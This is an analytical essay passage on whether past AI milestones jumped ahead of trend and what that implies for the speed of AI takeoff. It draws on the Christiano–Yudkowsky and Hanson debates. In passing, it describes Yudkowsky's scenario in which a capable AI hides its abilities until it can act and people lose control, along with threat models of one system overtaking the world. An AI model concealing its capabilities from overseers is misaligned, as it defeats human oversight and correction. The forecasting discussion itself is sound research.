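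Any series of record scores that only rises can be turned into a straight line by choosing the scale in hindsight. Suppose the best scores in four successive years are 10, 11, 12 and 40. A scale that converts them to 0, 1, 2 and 3 removes the jump in the last year. Someone choosing a metric in hindsight can just as easily create a jump, for instance by switching to a test that gives credit only for perfect answers.

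An analyst who fixes the metric beforehand can't do either. Paul Christiano replied along these lines, offering to make gradualist predictions about the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any benchmark in current use. If Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, he could propose others. According to Alexander's essay, Christiano thought an objection with no measurable alternative deserved scepticism.

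I find this reply persuasive as far as the metric goes.

The organisers of the chess, ImageNet, speech and protein tests all chose their metrics before deep learning arrived, so nobody picked them to make its progress look smooth. But analysts can still choose the scale and the baseline. ImageNet's organisers had settled on top-5 error by 2010, yet AlexNet comes out anywhere from 2.5 to 17 years ahead of trend, depending on those choices. To remove this ambiguity, forecasters would have to write down the scale, the baseline and the expected range before the next result appears.

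Choosing the metric in advance doesn't answer Gwern's point either, because a score can rise smoothly for years without showing when a useful or dangerous ability will arrive. Measures such as revenue or jobs are closer to what people care about, which is presumably why Christiano suggested them.

### How famous cases are selected

People remember milestones because they were surprising, so a list of famous results contains more jumps than a random sample would. Some of those jumps may be due to luck. Suppose 100 fields each produce one new result, and chance alone determines how far each result is ahead of or behind trend, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two years. On average, the luckiest field will be about five years ahead, a lead as large as most of the jumps in the table.

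Fame is only a rough guide to whether a milestone was a jump above trend, though. Rybka 3's jump was about as large as AlexNet's, but few people outside computer chess remember it. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is much better known, but it was not a jump above trend. Grace found something similar with older technologies. Many of the roughly ninety suggested jumps that AI Impacts (2019) collected turned out not to be jumps, and the researchers found others where they hadn't been looking.

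Constantin's language tasks are a small check on this bias, since the survey included them because their records were long enough to graph. None of them showed a jump when deep learning arrived. A better check would fix baselines in advance for a random sample of benchmarks and measure every new result for several years. Grace listed a more random sample of trends among the questions still open in 2020.

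## Sudden investment in neglected problems

DeepMind had far more money and people than earlier Go programmers, and this may account for much of AlphaGo's lead. When only a few people work on a problem, progress is slow, and they leave undone many improvements that a larger team could make. A rich organisation then makes those improvements within a year or two. The result looks like a leap in technology, although the main change was an increase in effort.

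If this is right, jumps should follow sudden increases in people, money or computing power, and should be rare where effort has been growing steadily.

### Turning effort into years

A simple model assumes that performance rises with the logarithm of all the effort so far:

performance = a + b × log₂(total effort)

Effort can mean person-years, dollars or computations, and *b* is the gain from each doubling of total effort. To get the same gain again, a field has to double its total effort again. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, many things work this way.

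If total effort doubles every *T* years, performance rises in a straight line. A newcomer who multiplies the total by *F* within *Y* years then puts the field ahead of that line by

years early = T × log₂(F) − Y

Suppose total effort had been doubling every two years and a newcomer raises it a hundredfold. That increase equals 6.6 doublings, or 13.3 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the newcomer takes two years, the result arrives 11.3 years early, just over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The table shows how much this figure depends on how fast effort was growing beforehand.

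| Earlier doubling time of total effort | Years of progress from a tenfold rise | Years of progress from a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 4 years | 13.3 | 26.6 |

A hundredfold rise in *yearly* effort has a smaller effect than the same rise in total effort, because the total also includes past work. If total effort doubles every two years, the latest year contributes 29% of it. If effort the next year is a hundred times higher, the total grows about 30-fold, which puts the field 8.8 years ahead of trend.

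Economists estimate the returns to research in a related way, by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs. If that ratio is constant, the logarithm of output rises in proportion to the logarithm of effort. The model suits games fairly well because Elo ratings are already logarithmic, with equal increases in rating multiplying the odds of winning by the same factor. But *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of such methods, warns that existing ones are limited in either applicability or accuracy.

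The model also assumes that extra effort keeps producing gains at the same rate. This wasn't true in Go from about 2000 to 2006, when faster processors hardly helped because programmers didn't yet have tree search to make use of the extra speed.

### Go before and after DeepMind

The Go programs of 2013 came from very small teams. Grace lists nine by individuals or pairs, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and five by university groups, including MoGo and Fuego. But growing numbers of programmers had worked on Go full time since about 1990, according to computer-go.info. The programs often ran on modest hardware, such as the dual-core laptops used at one event in November 2014.

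Grace thought it reasonable to assume that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over a few years, and so to tentatively attribute jumpy progress to something else. That assumption failed in Go within two years. David Silver said the AlphaGo team had 15 people, and the 2016 paper has 20 authors.

This was a large team for Go, but its effort was small compared with all the earlier work. If each of Grace's 14 programs had taken one person-year of work annually for a decade, the total would be 140 person-years. Twenty people working for two years would add 40, or 29%, which is about a third of a doubling. Under the model, that is far too little to produce a jump. The earlier programmers duplicated much of one another's work, so the total overstates what they achieved together. Even so, the number of people can't be the whole explanation.

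Computing power rose much more. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated the computation used to train 123 notable systems. This doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In late 2015 a separate group of systems appeared, starting with AlphaGo, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as systems on the existing trend. Sevilla and colleagues suppose that large companies' budgets made this possible.

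At the ordinary trend's doubling time of 5.7 months, computing power takes three to five years to grow that much. AlphaGo Fan was four or five years early compared with the best rival program of 2015. The two figures agree surprisingly well, but this may be partly luck, because the computing trend covers all of machine learning, not just Go. Sevilla and colleagues also chose the large systems by eye, then set a numerical threshold that would pick them out, and they say other readings of the data are possible.

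AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero stand out even among the large systems. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the record-setting systems from 2016 on, it explained 66% of the variation with these two included and 93% without them. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used 1.5 times as much computation. If GPT-3 was on the large companies' trend, in which computation doubled about every ten months, AlphaGo Zero was about two years ahead of the trend. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the computing power to repeat the experiments in DeepMind's paper would cost about $35 million.

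Other Go programmers adopted neural networks at about the same time, and their results give some idea of what the method achieved without DeepMind's resources. One or two people at Facebook built DarkForest, which combined a network with tree search. By January 2016 it was a solid 5 dan on the KGS server, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen with neural networks reached 7 dan that month, one rank above the old record. AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones above the old record. Most of that lead therefore seems to have come from DeepMind's larger effort, which provided both hardware and new ideas such as the value network.

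### Poker and Dota 2

Poker also had a small research community and a sudden advance, but no rich newcomer. The advance came in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet any amount up to a fixed stack. The game has over 10^160 decision points, which makes it comparable in size to Go, and the players can't see each other's cards.

For almost 20 years, most poker programs had worked out a complete strategy in advance for a simplified game with about 10^14 situations. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) describes a program that works out its strategy during play, and only for the situation it is in. It looks a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate how much each possible hand would be worth from there. The network learned this from millions of random poker situations that the team had already solved.

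Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is a forced bet that starts each game. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizable, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to professionals by 91. In late 2016 DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 492 over 44,852 games, a swing of 583 in under two years. But the two programs faced different opponents, and only 11 of DeepStack's 33 finished the 3,000 games the organisers had asked for. DeepStack's estimated margin against those 11 was 394.

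Exploitability gives a rough trend before DeepStack. It is the amount a program would lose to an opponent that knew its strategy and exploited it perfectly. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a game this large, but a simpler opponent's winnings give a minimum. That minimum was 4,675 for one of the programs from 2014 and 3,302 for the best one tested from 2016, a fall of 687 a year. The same test found no weakness in DeepStack. At the earlier rate, getting from 3,302 to zero would have taken 4.8 years. This is a weak estimate, because the trend has only two points and DeepStack may have weaknesses that the test missed.

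A good idea seems to explain the advance in poker better than a sudden increase in spending, because two small groups made it almost at once. DeepStack's ten authors worked at universities, and the program needed only one graphics card to play. Sevilla and colleagues found that systems trained with unusually little computation for their time often came from newer areas such as poker. A few weeks after DeepStack's games, Libratus, by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in two-player poker. Moravčík and colleagues note that Libratus used a similar technique, developed independently.

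Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, is closer to Go. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, lost to professionals at a tournament in August 2018 and beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by OpenAI's Dota team, credits 14 people with developing and training it, and 11 more with work on an earlier one-against-one version. Dota programs had no long record of ratings, so nobody can say how many years early the victory came. But outsiders could see the program's progress, because OpenAI had it play in public while it was still losing.

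Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend in the computation used to train game-playing systems from 2009 to 2022, perhaps because people hadn't worked on games as systematically as on vision and language. Training computation doubled fairly regularly in those fields, about every six months in vision and every five months in language. Because spending on games was erratic, a company that decided to spend heavily on one could get far ahead of everyone else.

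### AlexNet

Sudden investment doesn't explain AlexNet well. Three people built it and trained it on two graphics processors in less than a week. Their competitors included the laboratories of large companies. ImageNet was a big investment in labelled photographs, but every team in the contest had them, so that investment can't explain why AlexNet beat the others by nearly ten percentage points.

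AlexNet's size and hardware were not new either. According to Sevilla and colleagues, neural networks at least as large had existed since the early 2000s, and networks about as deep since 2010. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics processors by 2006. Sevilla and colleagues found that training computation began to grow faster around 2010 but saw no noticeable jump at that point.

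In image recognition, most of the investment came after the jump, as more teams entered ImageNet and Google bought the AlexNet team's company. This may help explain why errors kept falling so fast until 2015, but it can't explain AlexNet's own result. Many people were already working on image recognition in 2012, but most of them had neglected the method AlexNet used.

### Why crowded fields should jump less

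Paul Christiano thinks DeepMind could make so much progress on Go because there had been so little investment in playing it better. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people will work on it and try many approaches. They find the easy improvements early, which leaves fewer large ones for a newcomer to make at once. Christiano therefore expects large jumps mostly in small fields, and thinks they become rarer as a technology grows into an industry.

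Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, makes the related argument that if better results come from spending more to move along a known scaling law, a jump in results requires a jump in spending. In his view, forecasters can try to predict such a jump by modeling spending and asking who could pay for it. He gives AlphaGo as an example of a jump that came from investment.

Some people foresaw this possibility in Go. The game-AI specialist Alex Champandard recalled a gathering about a year before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, where experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress. Michael Bowling, who later helped build DeepStack, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. But people who knew that a company could do this did not necessarily know when it would, and DeepMind kept the match against Fan Hui secret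 for more than three months.

Shah also estimated the largest jump that extra spending might produce. Writing some time after GPT-3, he imagined that the United States had secretly spent five years on an AI programme comparable to the Manhattan Project. He put its cost at about $1 trillion, compared with $100 million for the leading AI projects of the time. The difference is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. OpenAI had estimated that the computation in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, so he put the jump at slightly under four years.

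The result depends heavily on that doubling time. The same programme would be 6.3 years ahead with the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary systems, and 11 years ahead, which passes AI Impacts' threshold, with the 9.9 months they found for large ones. Shah thought such a programme was pretty infeasible. He was answering a commenter who didn't recall Ajeya Cotra's forecasting report examining whether any major actor was secretly running one or would be open to it.

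### An uncrowded method in a crowded field

One commenter on Christiano's debates with Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's prediction depends on how one defines a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on powered, winged flight, but many more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Similarly, AI could be crowded while only a small group works on some "Technology X" that turns out to matter most. If Technology X produced a jump, a defender of Christiano's view could always say afterwards that it had been an uncrowded field.

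The commenter also questioned the direction of cause and effect. A field may attract many people because it offers a steady supply of small improvements. In that case, a crowded field is evidence that current progress is incremental, but weaker evidence that no large idea remains to be found.

Christiano replied that small groups do sometimes overtake everyone else on something people care about a lot, but that this accounts for a minority of progress. He also argued that people in a large field notice a new method and invest in it while it is still worse than the old one, so both methods improve continuously and observers can estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He accepted that a private project might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything, which would look like a jump to outsiders, but thought this was becoming less common.

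As Christiano argues, the deep learning milestones had early versions, such as Montréal's 2015 translation system and Cireşan's vision networks. Researchers had also tried deep learning on poker before DeepStack. But the early versions didn't always attract investment in time. Most ImageNet teams switched to neural networks only after AlexNet had won, when neural networks had already overtaken the older methods. Relying on Christiano's reply means assuming that people in a larger field would have paid attention sooner.

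### The spending of 2025 and 2026

AI is no longer neglected. The largest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI, so a newcomer has less room to outspend everyone. If a leading project costs $10 billion, Shah's trillion-dollar programme would be only 100 times larger, rather than 10,000 times. At the doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues found, this would put it three to five and a half years ahead.

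Higher spending has not yet produced a very large jump in general ability, although Greenblatt had thought one possible in 2025. The first reasoning models, in September 2024, were at most about two years ahead of trend on Epoch's index, as Christiano's view would predict for a crowded field. But progress on the index then roughly doubled in speed. A new training method can evidently speed up progress in a crowded field, even if its first version is not far ahead of trend.

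Some tasks within a crowded field may still be neglected. Many of the roughly 4,000 mathematics problems that OpenAI gave its model in 2026 had probably occupied only a few specialists, so a sudden increase in machine effort could solve many of them at once. Neglect can't explain why Alpöge and Claude were able to prove the Riemann hypothesis that November, because mathematicians had been working on it since 1859.

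## What the record implies about the speed of AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having very great ones. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output was doubling about every 25 years in 2022, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be very fast by ordinary standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts also lists, calls a takeoff slow only if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

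Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a takeoff that is fast by either definition. In his main scenario, world output keeps growing by a few per cent a year until some AI system no longer needs human institutions to get things done, and then everything changes within days. Before then, regulators might stop weaker systems, such as self-driving cars, from adding much to output, and a capable system might hide its abilities until it could use them. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

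A slow takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems and persuade governments to act. In a fast one, methods for controlling AI would have to be ready before anyone could try them on a comparable system.

World output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed because it can understate large advances in AI. Suppose people buy two kinds of goods in fixed proportions and spend half their money on each. If AI makes one kind ten times cheaper, they can afford 82% more of everything. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, a thousandfold larger advance, they can still afford only 100% more, because the other kind now takes nearly all their money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, also objects that people could lose control of events before growth speeds up at all.

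### From milestones to takeoff

The argument from deep learning's milestones to a slow takeoff has three premises:

1. Past jumps were small, mostly under five years and probably never much over ten.
2. The AI systems that could transform the world will develop in a similar way.
3. A system slightly ahead of trend on a test will also be only slightly ahead in its effects on the world.

Someone who expects a fast takeoff needs less evidence from the record. One clear jump is enough to show that jumps can happen in AI, though not that they are likely.

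The claim about past sizes is the best supported of the three, but it is still uncertain. AI Impacts wrote that it would consider a jump near AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, on a measure people were already trying to improve, but it had not looked closely for one. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 both pass that threshold on some baselines and miss it on others, so they should slightly raise the estimated chance of a jump near AGI.

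### How often technologies jump

Twenty of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of a hundred years or more. Only 12 had a jump of that size that was also robust, and ten events produced all of these large robust jumps. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

AI benchmarks most resemble the six trends that measured how well a product does its job, such as how much cotton a person can gin in a day. Two of the six had a jump of more than ten years, and none had a large one. But six trends are too few to support a firm conclusion. If large jumps were as common in this group as in the whole collection, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the six had one.

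These shares are upper bounds, since AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The researchers may also have missed a few jumps, because they followed some trends for only part of their history. Nuño Sempere, who tried to survey technologies without favouring the abrupt-looking ones, put the rate at 24%.

Rohin Shah thought AI's rate should be lower still, perhaps 5%. The field is over 60 years old, so researchers may already have made the easiest large improvements. Nobody has identified an AI equivalent of the new physics behind nuclear weapons. Predicting a jump near human-level ability is also more specific than predicting one at some point in a technology's history.

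A forecast needs a rate as well as a share, and the data support two very different rates. AI Impacts found 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. At that rate, a field that sets two records a year has a 25% chance of such a jump in a decade. The lower figure is probably closer for AI, because getting a century ahead of a trend is much harder when the trend is already steep.

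None of this limits AI if AI is unlike ordinary technologies. One argument for that view is based on evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second, which took about seven million years, led to mathematics and spaceships. If the 500 million years since complex animals appeared correspond to the history of AI since 1955, seven million years correspond to about one year.

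Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could miss large improvements in those abilities. Companies want useful AI, he argues, and will make such improvements as soon as they find them. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can make many kinds of task possible at once.

Christiano's reply seems right for systems that developers train directly on valuable tasks, but it is weaker for language model pretraining, which rewards predicting text. GPT-3's arithmetic was a by-product of that training, much as the human ability to do science was a by-product of evolution.

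### AlphaGo and the foom debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky publicly debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI could "foom", or improve so fast that one system overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected many organisations to improve many specialised parts over decades. When DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it was evidence for his side.

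Yudkowsky made three points. First, AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it, although Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to hold back rapid gains. Second, one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a fairly simple program, without buying components from a wider market. Third, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far above human level in two years, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky had expected self-improvement to drive a rapid takeoff, or "foom", so he took this as a sign that progress could be even faster than he had argued. In 2021 he added that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added very little to earlier AI technology.

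Hanson replied that AI had often made rapid progress on narrow tasks. The dispute was about whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and Hanson didn't expect one last tool to make that complexity unnecessary.

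Judging by DeepMind's own tests, adding the value network improved AlphaGo by roughly as much as two years of progress at the old rate. Switching to a residual network and merging the policy and value networks later added about two and a half years each. A single small addition to existing technology could therefore put a program a few years ahead of trend, as Yudkowsky said. But AlphaGo Zero's lead of perhaps a decade required several such additions, made within about two years, and a great deal of computing power.

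Hanson's point about narrowness also fits the measurements. If one field in twenty jumps ten years ahead and the others stay on trend, the average across fields is only half a year ahead. AlphaGo's success did not by itself improve translation or speech recognition. Epoch's index of AI capabilities, the broadest measure with a usable record, has never jumped by much more than two years at once.

This averaging only helps if fields advance separately, and they have become less separate since 2017. One language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at the past rate of progress, averaged over all fields. The breadth of today's models is hard to reconcile with that forecast and is closer to what Yudkowsky expected from general methods. But that breadth came gradually, over several years and many models.

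Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its latest Gemini models, which are more general than AlphaGo, use some of AlphaGo's techniques. The company expects AGI to combine Gemini's understanding of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Such a system would be more general than the separate tools Hanson describes, but it would still combine several tools.

### Innovations and industries

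Christiano thinks AlphaGo is a misleading example because Go was an innovation rather than an industry. An innovation comes from a few people trying something new. It may improve in leaps, but its effects are usually small at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered to the economy, and by then many companies were improving aeroplanes. Christiano expects powerful AI to come from an industry like this, with large budgets and a steady supply of improvements.

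He thinks AI could plausibly arrive about as abruptly as nuclear weapons did, but not much more so. Even the Manhattan Project took years and, by his estimate, cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that he thinks accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He argues that it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more dollars for the bombs to significantly improve destruction or deterrence per dollar.

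Yudkowsky answered that you can always find industries with smooth graphs. He argued that world output is smooth because it adds up so many things, and because a bottleneck in one part of a production chain limits the gain from improving another. He expects powerful AI to bypass those bottlenecks rather than speed up every part of the economy together. He also asked where to find the earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, or the currency that came a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

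The measured jumps slightly support Christiano's view. Speech recognition and machine translation already had commercial uses and large research communities, and their jumps were probably less than five years ahead of trend. The first reasoning models, which came from an industry with enormous budgets, were at most about two years ahead. The jumps that might exceed ten years were in Go and protein structure, where far fewer people were working. But the uncertainty in each case is about as large as the difference between the groups, and a dozen famous results are a poor sample.

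The faster progress that followed the reasoning models fits the industry view less well. In 2021 Christiano described deep learning as an industry "scaling up rapidly in an increasingly predictable way", with fewer and fewer big surprises. He was right that no huge jump was coming soon, but few forecasters had allowed for such a lasting acceleration.

### From scores to effects

Inferring effects on the world from test scores is the weakest part of the argument, because either can jump without the other. For example, nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in destruction per dollar.

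AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect this. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun might bring a huge jump in bullet speed, but it would also cost far more, so buyers would gain much less than the jump suggests. This argument assumes that people know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. DeepMind knew that beating a professional would be valuable, but it is less obvious that anyone knows in advance what score an AI system needs to run a company or a laboratory.

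An AI's score can also rise smoothly while its effect on society changes abruptly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 in a year results in a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 in a year transforms society.

Transatlantic flight is an example of a threshold. Aircraft were already faster than ships, but until 1919 none could cross the ocean without stopping. When one did, the speed of Atlantic crossings jumped 351 years ahead of trend. Similarly, an AI system could work a hundred times faster than a person but make too many mistakes to work alone. Once it becomes reliable enough, users get all of its speed at once.

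In reply to a version of this argument, AI Impacts says that people can usually combine a new technology with their own skills before it can replace them. For example, drivers used computers to navigate long before cars could drive themselves. This makes the effects of crossing many thresholds more gradual, but AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't work for every skill. If a person has to check each step, much of the machine's speed is lost.

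Measuring jumps in years of progress also hides their practical size, which depends on how fast the field is improving. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was doubling every 135 days in 2025. At that pace, a two-year jump would be a 42-fold increase. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would be followed by one with a horizon of about 500 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work. AI Impacts wouldn't classify this jump as even a moderate discontinuity.

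### AI that speeds up AI research

People did the research behind every trend used as a baseline, using computers as tools. If AI takes over much of that work, the past rate of progress may no longer show how long the next improvement should take.

In a partly imagined argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky discussed computer chips, whose density had been doubling every year and a half. He asked whether minds running a million times faster than human ones would still need a year and a half to design the next generation. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so if everything sped up equally, the next generation would take 47 seconds. But building a factory and running an experiment take time however fast anyone thinks.

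The same limit applies to AI research. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work makes research only twice as fast, while automating 80% makes it five times as fast and 95% twenty times. Most of the acceleration comes late, when AI takes over the last few tasks. If some of those tasks are long training runs, the speed-up may stay well below the higher figures.

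Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration should start gently. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. Both points are reasons to expect weak acceleration at first, but neither shows how long it would stay weak.

The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't yet show a strong feedback loop. Epoch's index began rising faster when reasoning models arrived but hasn't accelerated since, and Google DeepMind's own index has risen steadily. METR's doubling time got shorter, as we would expect from a feedback loop, but new training methods and higher spending could also explain that.

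A steady trend doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI either. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI's help. To separate AI's contribution from the rising difficulty, a company would have to measure how much longer its researchers take without AI.

Forecasts can't yet settle how fast AI takeoff will be. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve explosively, has been fairly accurate so far. But it puts most of that acceleration in 2027, so its accuracy mostly supports its forecast of the period before it.

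If AI made research five times faster, a field would move another four years ahead of its old trend every year, even if no single release was a jump. The record of past jumps would be little help in forecasting such a speedup.

### Fast without a jump

Abruptness and speed are separate questions. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (Martin, 2020) uses "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a single very steep curve, without a sudden step or a switch to a new kind of growth. One such curve is a hyperbola. Suppose world output doubles in four years, then two, then one, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, but after seven years the economy is eight times its original size, and the curve would go to infinity at the end of the eighth year if nothing stopped it.

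Even steady exponential growth in AI can look sudden to people watching the whole economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world in which AI can do any work a person can, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table applies this to an AI sector whose output triples every year while human output stays at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
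|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet the economy grows only 7% in year 2, and three years later it doubles in a year. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would grow only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. That would count as a fast takeoff, although AI's growth would be just as smooth.

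Tom Davidson's model of AI progress is also continuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that the model's central forecast is about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. AI significantly better than people would follow within another year. Governments would have to respond to most of the change within those three years, which is less time than passed between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra.

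A steep curve can also give one developer a decisive lead without any jump. A contributor to the forum thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* points out that companies release new systems only periodically, perhaps every two months, so outsiders see a smooth curve as a series of steps. At the current rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, two months' progress is a little over 2 points. If research ran ten times faster, two months' progress would be 23 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A company two months ahead of its rivals would then have a far more capable system, even if all of them were exactly on trend.
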